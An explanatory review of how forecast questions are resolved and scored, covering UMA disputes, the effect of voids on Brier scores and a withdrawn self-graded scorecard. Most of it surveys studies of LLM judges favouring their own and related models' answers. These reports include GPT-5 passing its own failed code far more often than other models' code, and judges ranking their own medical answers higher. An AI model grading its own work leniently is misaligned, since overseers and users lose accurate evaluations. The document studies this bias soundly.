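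A nearly unanimous vote is weak evidence that a question was clear when a few wallets hold most of the votes and dissenters pay a penalty. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 98.6% of voting power backed "no" on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Many traders were still angry about the result.

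### How language models judge disputed markets

Wen and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace the vote. They collected 259 disputed Polymarket questions that later reached a final resolution. Five models searched the web for evidence and applied Polymarket's rules. Each model answered three times, and Wen and colleagues took the majority answer.

DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final outcome on 89.6% of the questions, Qwen Max on 89.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88.0% and GPT-4o on 78.4%. GPT-4o had scored 89.3% in the Chainlink test of heavily traded questions, most of them presumably undisputed. The two tests used different search systems, but the drop is consistent with disputed questions being harder.

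The top three scores look impressive for disputed questions, but there are reasons for caution. The models had instructions to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a model might still have come across the result in its search or training data. Wen and colleagues also don't report how many of the 259 markets ended in no. If 85% did, a program that always answered no would have scored 85%. Because many disputes are about timing, some of these questions may also have become easy once the deadline had passed.

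More importantly, a model can agree with UMA and still be wrong. In March 2025, Polymarket had a market of about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed yes early, someone else challenged it, and UMA's process accepted the yes, although Liu and colleagues found that no qualifying agreement existed. In a test of agreement with UMA, a model that correctly answered no would count as wrong. On the suit question, a model would lose credit in the same test for agreeing with DL News about what the press had reported.

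Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs on 96% of the questions, but this consistency doesn't help much either, because a model can repeat a mistake as reliably as a correct answer.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which markets would be disputed. After showing four models twelve examples, they gave them the rules and dates of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed markets. Guessing would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 57.0% accuracy, while GPT-4o scored 40.0%.

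Even the best result would be of little practical use. Claude flagged 34% of the disputed markets, but also about 20% of the undisputed ones. At a dispute rate of 1%, it would flag roughly 2,000 of every 10,000 markets, and people would later dispute only about 34 of those.

Wen and colleagues conclude that wording doesn't decide which markets people dispute, and that events outside the rules matter more. The evidence only partly supports this. No one can tell from a rule's text that someone will propose an answer too early, so even a perfect judge of vagueness would miss many disputes. But the models may simply be poor at noticing vague wording. Either way, relying on models like these to remove troublesome questions before a forecasting test would be risky.

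### What voiding does to a score

A resolver that can't decide may void the question. The score over many questions then depends on which ones the resolver voids, even if voiding any one of them seems fair because nobody gains or loses on that question.

Take again the 100 forecasts at 80%, of which 70 come true, for a Brier score of 0.220. If the resolver voids ten of the 30 misses, 90 forecasts remain:

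(70 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) / 90 = 0.173

After the voids, 78% of the remaining events happened, up from 70% before. The record looks better calibrated because 78% is close to the 80% forecast, but the forecasts haven't changed, and every remaining verdict is correct.

Voids affect comparisons between forecasters as well. A rival who gave 60% to the same 100 events would also score 0.220, because the true rate of 70% lies exactly halfway between the two forecasts. Which questions the resolver voids then decides who wins:

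| Voided | Score at 80% | Score at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| Ten misses | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Ten hits | 0.240 | 0.227 |
| Seven hits and three misses | 0.220 | 0.220 |

The last row shows that voids do no harm on average if they fall evenly on hits and misses. In general, if a resolver voids a share v of the questions, and the forecasts on those questions had an average score of s against an overall score of S, the score improves by

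v(s − S) / (1 − v)

For the ten misses this gives 0.1 × (0.64 − 0.220) / 0.9, or 0.047. Voiding a single miss improves the 80% forecaster's score about 70% as much as turning that miss into a hit. It is also much harder to catch, because a checker can show that a verdict is false, but a void may just look cautious.

Voids can bias scores even if the resolver is trying to be fair. Because it is harder to prove that something did not happen, a cautious resolver may confirm the events that happened and void many of the questions about events that didn't. This makes forecasters who gave high probabilities look more accurate and removes some of the best forecasts from those who gave low ones. The effect was negligible in the FutureSearch study, which had only 5 voids among 1,499 questions.

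Evaluations should therefore report the void rate next to any score, ideally with the probabilities forecast on the voided questions. Naming the resolver and the grounds for voiding before anyone forecasts would also leave less room for discretion when questions are resolved.

### A scorecard that its publisher withdrew

In July 2026, WorldMonitor's founder published a breakdown of the site's forecasting results, including the unflattering parts, in *We Grade Our Own Forecasts* (Habib, 2026). Of the 124 forecasts that had been through resolution, the site's program had voided 92, or 74%. The other 32 had a Brier score of 0.202.

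Habib compared this with the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. That score is easy to beat when few events happen, and only 5 of the 32 had happened according to the published table. Someone who gave every event a probability of 5/32, about 16%, would have scored 0.132. We can also infer very little from the 32 forecasts about the other 92. Depending on how those would have turned out, the average score over all 124 could in principle have been between 0.05 and 0.79.

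In October 2026 the site withdrew its scores after an audit. WorldMonitor's documentation describes these faults:

- The program could not read the feeds for cyber threats and infrastructure outages properly. It found no records, counted zero and resolved the questions no.
- Some questions went to LLM judges, which worked from a selection of news items. The program chose the items by matching words from a question template, and didn't exclude items published after the deadline. Of 27 yes-or-no verdicts, 14 had no support in the sources they cited, and another was probably wrong.
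- The program reopened questions it had already resolved, so some forecasts counted more than once.
- It scored some forecasts on a later probability instead of the first one published.
- It resolved some questions on prices from days after the deadline.
- It recorded some voids as cases where a feed had no data, when the data were there and the program had failed to read them.

The first fault probably explains why cyber was the site's best category in July, with a score of 0.111 on 11 forecasts, and infrastructure was the worst, at 0.286. If the program resolved every question in both categories as "no", the scores depend only on the forecasts. Forecasts of about 33% would score 0.111, and forecasts of about 53% would score 0.286. Neither score would measure skill at forecasting cyber attacks or outages.

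None of this shows self-leniency. Fixed rules set WorldMonitor's probabilities, with a language model supplying at most one of the inputs, so the LLM judges were not grading their own forecasts. The faults also didn't all favor the forecaster. Using a later probability would usually help, because later forecasts can draw on more news, but the false noes would have hurt any forecast above 50%. The audit's findings look much more like poor engineering than leniency, though a company has a motive to grade its own product generously.

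The audit also raised the void rate, because correcting the errors turned many old verdicts into voids and because the earlier rate had included unpublished test forecasts, which were rarely voided. Of the 375 published forecasts, 356 (94.9%) were void by 8 October, leaving 19 to score. The site now aims to void less than 15% of new forecasts. It won't publish scores again until it has at least 30 separate forecasts, including at least five that came true and five that didn't.

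### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

WorldMonitor's audit checked the site's own grading. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions allow a more independent check, because outsiders graded them too. Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted what technology would be like in 2009. In a 2010 essay, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil graded 147 of these predictions and counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He therefore rated 86% as entirely or essentially correct.

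Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, organised volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009 independently and published the results on the forum LessWrong in 2013. He had divided the text into 172 predictions. A little over 40% of the volunteers' verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", and about as many were "false" or "weakly false". In the rest, the volunteer couldn't decide.

The gap is large, but it doesn't measure how much Kurzweil favored his own predictions. The two lists divided the predictions differently, and Kurzweil's grades had no "cannot decide" option. Kurzweil might also grade everyone's predictions more generously than the volunteers do. Testing this would require Kurzweil and the volunteers to grade another forecaster's predictions too, as in the grid for models A and B.

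Loose wording probably accounts for part of the gap. Kurzweil predicted, for instance, that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery by 2009. Some people owned such devices that year, but whether the prediction came true depends on how many owners count as "common".

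## Telling self-favouring from ordinary judging error

Researchers who study LLM judges can run the comparisons missing from Kurzweil's case. They now have several ways to estimate self-preference, and each corrects an error that a simpler method leaves in.

### The gap between a judge's own scores and everyone else's

The simplest estimate of self-favouring is the average score a judge gives its own answers minus the average it gives other models' answers. In the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues, this gap was +0.86 on a seven-point scale for GPT-5.5 and −0.67 for Grok 4.3. Such gaps partly reflect how good each model's work is, as in the grid for models A and B.

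*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the raw gap can be. Models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judged pairs of answers to 194 prompts, with every family judging every pair in both orders. No model judged its own answers, so the experiment measures family preference. Qwen favoured its own family by 16.0 percentage points on the raw gap, while Yi disfavoured its own by 0.4. Across the four families, the gaps closely tracked the strength of each family's answers, with a correlation of 0.95.

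Comparing how different judges grade the same family's answers gives a different result. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time when Qwen judged and 54.4% when the other three families did. Yi's answers won 49.7% of the time when Yi judged and 42.1% when the others did. Each family therefore favoured its own answers by 7.6 percentage points. The raw gap had exaggerated Qwen's favouritism because Qwen's answers were good, and hidden Yi's because Yi's answers were weak.

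A judge that has to pick a winner can't be lenient to both sides, so general leniency isn't a problem here. But the judges used as the reference also grade their own families. If Llama, Gemma and Qwen each mark Yi down when it competes with their own family, Yi's lift partly reflects their bias. Evidence from human verdicts eases this concern. When Awuni and colleagues added the human verdict to their statistical model, on 248 comparisons where two human annotators agreed, the family effect hardly changed.

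### Subtracting an outside verdict

A more direct approach is to ask how often the judge's answers deserved to win. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the probability that a judge prefers its own answer as

σ(δ + b)

where δ is the true difference in quality, b is the extra credit the judge gives itself, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The judge's win rate for itself mixes δ and b together. Their measure, the DBG score, subtracts the win rate that an unbiased judge would give, which is the average of σ(δ).

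No unbiased judge exists, so the study used the combined verdict of three models from other families (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as its "gold" verdict. On a sample of 100 prompts, this verdict agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

The subtraction can reverse a conclusion. When Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B answered the same prompts, Qwen had 54.5% of the wins under the gold verdict. Qwen as judge gave itself 52.3%, so it slightly underrated itself. A comparison with Llama's judging alone, which gave Qwen 50.0%, would have suggested mild favouritism by Qwen.

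Chen, Wang and colleagues also report that larger models are less biased. When Qwen models of different sizes competed against Llama-3.1-70B, the DBG score was 41.7 points for the smallest, which has half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model.

Poor judging could explain the smallest model's score more simply. If its answers deserve to win 8% of the time but it picks winners at random, it will give itself about 50% of the wins. Its DBG score will then be 42 points, even if it has no tendency to favour itself, because the score corrects for the quality of the judge's answers but not for the quality of its judging.

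### Deserved and harmful self-preference

Gold judges are unnecessary when questions have an answer key. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (MMLU) and programming tasks checked by running tests (MBPP+). Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven fixed opponents. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and if it picked different winners, the result counted as a tie.

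The informative cases are those where exactly one of the two answers is right. If the judge prefers its own answer and that answer is right, the preference is deserved, or "legitimate" in the paper's terms. If the judge prefers its own wrong answer to a right one, the preference is harmful. Two rates follow from this:

- The deserved share is the proportion of a judge's votes for itself in which its answer was the right one.
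- The harmful rate is the proportion of a judge's wrong answers that it preferred to a right one.

The two rates have different denominators, so both can be high. On MATH500, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were deserved, yet its harmful rate was 86%. This can happen when a strong model makes few mistakes but votes for itself in most of those cases. Suppose Qwen is right in 190 of 200 pairs and votes for itself in 180 of those. It is wrong in the other ten and votes for itself in eight of them. Then 180 of its 188 votes for itself are deserved (96%), but its harmful rate is eight out of ten (80%).

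The 86% is less reliable than it looks because it is a simple average over the seven opponents. Qwen's harmful rate was 100% against five of them, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. The five included some small models that must rarely have solved a problem Qwen got wrong, so those 100% rates are probably based on very few cases.

Across judges on MATH500 and MMLU, models that made fewer mistakes were generally more likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. Chen, Wei and colleagues describe this as overconfidence, and it need not involve favouritism. A model that works out a sum as 15 will tend to mark 15 as correct when grading, whoever wrote the answer.

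### Regression, and removing general leniency

Many judges give marks instead of picking a winner, which brings general leniency back in. Spiliopoulou and colleagues handle it with a regression, a statistical model that splits each mark into several parts. For judge j, it reads

mark = α + δⱼ + βⱼS + γⱼ(own) + λ(family) + η + ε

S is the mark that human experts gave to the same answer. δⱼ is the judge's general leniency, and βⱼ measures how closely its marks follow the experts'. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γⱼ is the judge's extra leniency toward its own answers. "Family" is 1 if a related model wrote the answer, so λ is the extra leniency toward related models' answers. The remaining terms are a constant α, an adjustment η for the quality being marked (such as helpfulness or conciseness), and random error ε.

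Suppose βⱼ is 0.8, γⱼ is 0.25, and the other adjustments are zero. If the experts gave two answers 0.5 each, we would expect the judge to give another model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. The logic is the same as in the grid, except that βⱼ allows a judge's leniency to change steadily with quality.

The data covered nine models' answers to 596 prompts, with three people marking each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves, while Llama 3 8B marked itself down. These effects were small, but the differences between models were also small, with most averages between 0.90 and 1. A gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about as large as the self-favouring effect.

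The method depends on how well the experts' marks capture quality, and the annotators' agreement was modest (Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the reference marks are noisy, a regression gives quality too little weight, and some of a strong model's real advantage can end up in γⱼ. Strong models would then look lenient towards themselves and weak ones self-critical, which is roughly what the results show. Noise can't explain all of the results, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model than GPT-4o, also favoured itself. The main results also held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human marks with marks from unrelated models and, separately, when they removed the weakest models.

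Chae and colleagues used a similar regression but estimated quality from the scores of all ten judges instead of human marks. They estimated average self-leniency at +0.18 points with all ten judges, and at +0.003 without the two that barely distinguished between the choices. A judge that gives nearly everything a 6 will overrate weak work, including its own if that is weak. Poor discrimination can therefore show up as self-leniency in the regression, much as guessing can in the DBG score.

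One could also compare only answers of equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give marks out of ten to 20 models' answers to 100 questions, and treated two answers as equal if their average marks were within 0.25 points. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer from such a pair, and subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons that excluded its own answers. They included only judges that had picked the better answer in at least 80% of pairs where the gap was 2.5 points or more.

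That entry test screens out judges that guess at everything, but a judge could pass it and still guess when answers are close. The matching is also rough, because GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when marking the same answer, more than twice the margin within which marks count as equal. If a strong model's answer and a weak model's answer receive the same noisy mark, the strong model's answer is more likely to be the better one, so the strong model's preference for it may be partly deserved. This could contribute to the paper's finding that more capable models often show more self-preference.

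### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

The control designed by Roytburg and colleagues deals with poor judging directly. They start by splitting the gap between how often a judge votes for itself and how often it deserves to win:

bias = (1 − a) × w − a × (1 − r)

Here a is the judge's accuracy, the share of comparisons in which its own answer is actually better. The judge votes for itself at rate w when its answer is worse and at rate r when it is better. The first part of the formula is the credit the judge gives itself for worse answers, and the second is the credit it fails to give itself for better ones.

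Take a judge with an accuracy of 0.8 that votes for itself 50% of the time when it is wrong and 90% of the time when it is right:

bias = 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02

The judge sides with half of its own inferior answers, but it also fails to recognise some of its good ones. These errors nearly cancel, so the net bias is only two points and the judge looks almost perfectly fair. For a judge that always guesses, w and r are both 0.5 and the formula reduces to 0.5 − a. This judge appears to favour itself if its answers are weak and to underrate itself if they are strong.

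Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on w, which is essentially the harmful rate. But w also includes guesses and mistakes unrelated to self-favouring. The questions a model answers wrongly are mostly hard for it, and it may well be bad at judging anyone's answers to them.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

The control keeps the question, the judge and the better answer the same, and changes only the author of the worse one. Say the correct answer to a mathematics problem is 12 and the judge had answered 15. The judge first compares its own solution with a correct one. It then compares the correct solution with a third model's wrong one, which might say 14. The excess is

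(probability of voting for its own wrong answer) − (probability of voting for the other model's wrong answer)

A judge that is guessing, or that falls for any plausible solution, should pick its own wrong answers about as often as other models' wrong answers, so the excess should be near zero. A positive excess means that the judge picks its own wrong answers more often. When several other models also failed a question, Roytburg and colleagues averaged over them. They showed the judge each pair in both orders. For open-ended tasks with no answer key, the "wrong" answer is the one that outside models judged worse.

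They applied the control to four earlier experiments, including the two by Chen's teams. The table shows some of the results as percentages. Subtraction gives the figures for other models' wrong answers.

| Judge | Benchmark | Votes for own wrong answer | Votes for another's wrong answer | Excess | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MATH500 | 28.3 | 30.4 | −2.1 | 73 |
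| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 53.9 | 51.1 | 2.8 | 173 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 | 873 |

Without the control, both large models in the first two rows seemed to favour their own mistakes on MATH500. The control shows that Llama-3.1-70B was slightly more willing to accept another model's mistake than its own, so its 28.3% is ordinary error. For Qwen2.5-72B, about a third of the original figure remains. The 20.0 is statistically significant, but it comes from only 20 cases, so its exact size is very uncertain.

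Results for the smallest Qwen model confirm the suspicion about guessing. It voted for its own worse answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' worse answers 50.0% of the time, both close to chance. On the same benchmark and against the same opponent, this model had received a DBG score of 41.7 points.

### How much self-preference survives

Roytburg and colleagues conclude from 37,448 evaluation pairs that only 10.4% of measured self-preference exceeded the control. The complementary figure, 89.6%, is harder to interpret because the abstract, main text and lay summary each describe it differently. Based on the results table, it appears to be the average percentage reduction across 50 of the 54 rows, leaving out four on news summaries.

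If so, the 10.4% is an average over judges that differ widely, and "only a tenth is real" is a fair summary of that average but a poor description of any particular judge. A judge with a negative excess counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets judges that favour themselves. In 28 of the 54 rows, the excess was still positive and statistically significant.

Self-preference nearly vanished on MATH500, where only two of the eleven judges kept a significant excess. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) reports a similar finding for four models on another task with checkable results. But on MMLU, which also has an answer key, seven of the eleven judges kept a significant excess. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that models may prefer the style of argument they learned in training, even when the final answer is a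 single letter.

Larger judges generally kept more of their bias. For the Qwen models on MMLU, the excess rose with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters through 10.3, 12.9 and 17.1 to 19.3 at 72 billion. *Beyond the Surface* found that larger models are less biased, but the two studies measure different things. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the 32-billion-parameter model voted for its own worse answers less than half as often as the smallest model did, but about half of those votes went beyond what the control could explain.

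The trend has exceptions, such as the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models on MATH500, and it may not extend to current models, since nearly all of these judges date from 2024 or earlier. Chae and colleagues found a near-zero average with much newer judges, but those judges scored lists of story ingredients rather than written answers.

Asking the judge to reason before voting has mixed effects. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it lowered the harmful rate, for example from 71% to 56% for Qwen2.5-32B on MATH500. The rate was 35% for a related model trained to reason at length. With the control applied, reasoning reduced the excess for all five judges tested on MMLU but raised it for three of the five on MATH500. Reasoning may therefore prevent many mistakes without reliably removing the favouritism in those that remain.

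### How good is the match?

The control works only if the substitute answer is about as bad as the judge's own, and two answers can both lose to a third without being equally bad. On the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for the substitutes. This apparent self-criticism is surprising because the data came from the set-up of a 2024 study that had linked self-preference to models recognising their own writing. But GPT-4's substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better.

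The match seems reasonable for most of the other tests. Judges with high win rates tended to have substitutes from models with high win rates (a correlation of 0.85). Family preference could also distort the control, since a judge that favours its relatives' mistakes as well as its own would show too small an excess. The results changed little when Roytburg and colleagues excluded substitutes from the same family.

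Even when both answers are wrong, a judge that answered 15 may prefer 15 to 14 because it still judges 15 to be correct. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes with the same wrong final answer, so that only the working and wording differed. Averaged over the three benchmarks with answer keys, Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell from 12.8 points to 7.9, Qwen2.5-32B's stayed near 12, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. Agreement with its own final answer may explain part of Qwen2.5-72B's excess, but it doesn't explain the excess in general.

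### A mistake the judge can't see

Self-grading can be unreliable even when the excess is zero. Llama-3.1-70B showed no favouritism on MATH500, but it still gave 28% of its vote to its own wrong answer when a correct one was beside it. Relying on its verdicts would inflate the marks for the model's work, whether the errors came from self-preference, guessing or repeating the same faulty reasoning.

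Self-grading in practice is often harder than these tests, because a model checking its own finished answer usually has no correct alternative to compare it with, so nothing prompts it to look for the error. The right remedy depends on the cause. Hiding the author's name, or rewording the answer so that the judge can't recognise its own style, might reduce favouritism, but neither would help a judge that doesn't know the right answer.

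## How far judges favour their own answers, and why

Self-preference varies widely between judges and between tasks. In studies from 2026, some judges showed none, some marked their own answers down, and one passed its own failed programs twenty times as often as other developers' failed programs. The cause matters for forecasts because some of the likely causes apply only when the judge reads a piece of writing, and a judge resolving a forecast may never see one.

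### Passing one's own failed tests

A rubric breaks a judgment into separate yes-or-no criteria, much as resolution criteria do for a forecast. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins had twelve models answer the same tasks and then judge all twelve sets of answers, one criterion at a time. The judges saw only text, but on two of the three benchmarks a program could check whether their judgments were correct. IFEval checks whether answers follow simple instructions, such as a ban on commas, and LiveCodeBench runs code against hidden tests.

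Pombal and colleagues looked at the criteria that an answer had really failed, and counted how often the judge marked them as met. They divided a judge's rate for its own failures by its average rate for other developers' models. A judge that is equally lenient to everyone gets a ratio of 1. These are some of the results for LiveCodeBench:

| Judge | Own failures passed | Other developers' failures passed | Ratio |
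|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on this benchmark, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It could be this accurate despite favouring itself because it failed only 337 of more than 5,600 tests. It wrongly passed 128 of those failures. If it had treated its own work as it treated other developers', it would have passed about 6, so self-preference raised its score by roughly 2 points out of 100. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was much lower, but it had 2,095 failures, and the same calculation gives it an extra 7 points. A judge with a high ratio can therefore inflate its own score less than a judge with a low ratio, if it has fewer failures.

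The ratio of 20 also overstates GPT-5's favouritism, because a strong model's remaining mistakes tend to be subtle. On tests that GPT-5 and another model both failed, GPT-5 passed its own failed answers 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen3 235B's. Each comparison uses just over 200 tests, so these ratios are imprecise, but they are still large. GPT-oss-120B's ratio was less consistent. It was only 1.1 among programs that the twelve judges graded correctly 50% to 60% of the time, but 8.4 among slightly harder ones.

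On IFEval the effect was much smaller, with ratios from 0.98 to 1.47 and only two of the twelve judges clearly above 1. The judges were still bad at spotting failures. Gemma 3 4B passed 141 of its own 143 failures (99%) and 96% of other developers' failures, so it was very lenient overall but hardly more lenient towards its own answers.

More reasoning didn't reduce the bias. With reasoning effort set to high, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved its accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92%, but its ratio rose from about 1.0 to 1.6. It seems to have become better at catching other models' failures than its own.

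The third benchmark, HealthBench, covers medical conversations and includes matters of taste, such as tone. No program can check these, so the reference was a majority vote of five models. GPT-5 passed its own failures 1.5 times as often as other models' failures, while Llama 4 Maverick did so 0.7 times as often. After an adjustment for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overscored itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by nearly 11. These figures are probably too low for the GPT models, because one of the five voting models was GPT-oss-120B. When Pombal and colleagues left each judge's own family out of the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

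### Where judges place their own medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, covers newer models. Eight of them answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search platform. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, without names and in random order. The main measure is

(average place from the seven outside judges) − (place from the answer's own author)

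A positive difference means a model ranked its own answer closer to first than the other judges did. Writing good answers doesn't by itself raise a model's difference, since every judge ranks the same answer. The differences below are the published ones, and the average places follow from them and from how often each judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

| Judge | Place it gave itself | Place outside judges gave it | Difference |
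|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers near the top, although the outside judges placed them near the middle. Claude Opus 5's bias looks moderate, but the outside judges already ranked it second on average, so it could hardly have gained more than one place. Ansari and colleagues found no link between answer quality and bias, and infer that the bias depends on the individual judge. They may be right, but the ranking can't show how much Opus would have favoured itself if the outside judges had ranked it lower.

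The average is also slightly inflated, because a judge that moves its own answer up the ranking pushes other answers down, which makes their authors look more generous to themselves by comparison. If each judge moves its own answer up by d places, the other seven answers in its ranking drop by d/7 places on average. The measured average is therefore d + d/7, so an average of 1.22 corresponds to a d of about 1.07.

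A more serious limitation is that the reference consists entirely of other models. Physicians haven't finished their blinded review of the answers. If GPT-5.6 Sol's answers contain correct details that the other seven models fail to credit, some of its preference for them is justified.

The five rubric scores that each judge gave alongside its ranking are a poor guide to favouritism, because they also depend on how harshly the judge scores everyone. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competitors. It apparently scores everyone harshly.

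Removing the rubric, a possible cause because it might reward a style that some models share, did not weaken the effect. When the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality alone, the average difference was 1.26 places. The difference was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models judged conversations with a simulated patient.

### Judges that mark themselves down

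Results are more mixed on tasks other than the medical one. Yang and colleagues matched answers of about equal quality and found that eight of 20 models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43% from pairs without its own answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%.

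Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the same model that was nearly twice as likely to pass its own failed programs as other developers'. Evidently a model can grade its own prose harshly but its own code leniently, so a self-preference figure measured on one kind of work could have the wrong sign for another.

### Preference for relatives

Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so they may favour one another's answers as well as their own. Awuni and colleagues tested this with four model families, and no model judged its own answers. Across 9,312 judgments, answers did better by an average of 6.7 percentage points when the judge came from the same family. The advantage was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, with Qwen and Yi in between.

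A 6.7-point effect is enough to affect a close ranking. In a May 2026 snapshot of the AlpacaEval leaderboard, neighbouring models in the top ten typically differed by about 1.1 points, although the two scales aren't strictly comparable. The true effect may also be larger. Judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the order of the answers changed, and the study counted all of those as ties, which left any family preference in them out of the average.

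In the medical study, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this figure includes the judge's own answer and so can't show family preference separately. But the two published averages allow a rough split. Let x be the lift a judge gives its own answer, and y the lift it gives its sibling's answer, both compared with judges from other families. Since the sibling is one of the seven outside judges in the main measure,

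x − y/7 = 1.22 and (x + y)/2 = 1.27

which gives x ≈ 1.4 and y ≈ 1.2. On this estimate, a sibling's answer gets more than four-fifths of the lift that a judge gives its own. The programming tests contain an even more striking case. GPT-oss-120B passed its own failures at 6 times the rate for unrelated models, and GPT-5's failures at 9 times that rate.

Any explanation of self-preference therefore has to cover relatives as well. A model's fondness for itself in particular would be too narrow.

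### Do judges recognise their own work?

An early and influential explanation was that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model pairs of news summaries and asked each model either which summary was better or which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

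The researchers then tested whether changing a model's ability to recognise its own writing would also change its self-preference. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles to pick out their own writing, and both became more than 90% accurate. Self-preference rose linearly with recognition, including on a second set of articles not used in training. As a control, they trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as judging length or counting vowels. Those copies fell on the same line, which suggests that the link was not produced by something peculiar to the recognition training.

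They also considered whether causation might run the other way, with models identifying their own summaries because those were better. If the training had improved the summaries, the judges should have preferred them to the original models' summaries, but on average they slightly preferred the original models'.

This is suggestive, but Panickssery and colleagues themselves say the correlation doesn't prove causation. For both questions, the model had to choose between the same two texts, and training made the models more confident in such choices. A model that has learned to pick its own summary for one question may therefore pick it for the other too. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) raises a different objection, that a model may rate a certain style as good and therefore both write in it and reward it. Some of the preference may also have been ordinary judging error,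 which on average accounted for most of the self-preference in the earlier experiments that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined.

Recognition is also much harder without a second text to compare. When models were shown one summary at a time, only GPT-4 could distinguish authors at all, and it classified nearly all the summaries, including its own, as someone else's. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that later models were still poor at the task, even when given a list of possible authors.

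Pombal and colleagues re-tested the idea on rubrics. They asked nine judges whether they had written each answer, then split each judge's own answers by its reply:

| Benchmark | Ratio where the judge claimed the answer | Ratio where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |

When grading programs, judges were much too generous to work they claimed as their own and harsher than usual on the rest. On IFEval, the figures for claimed and unclaimed work are too close to tell apart.

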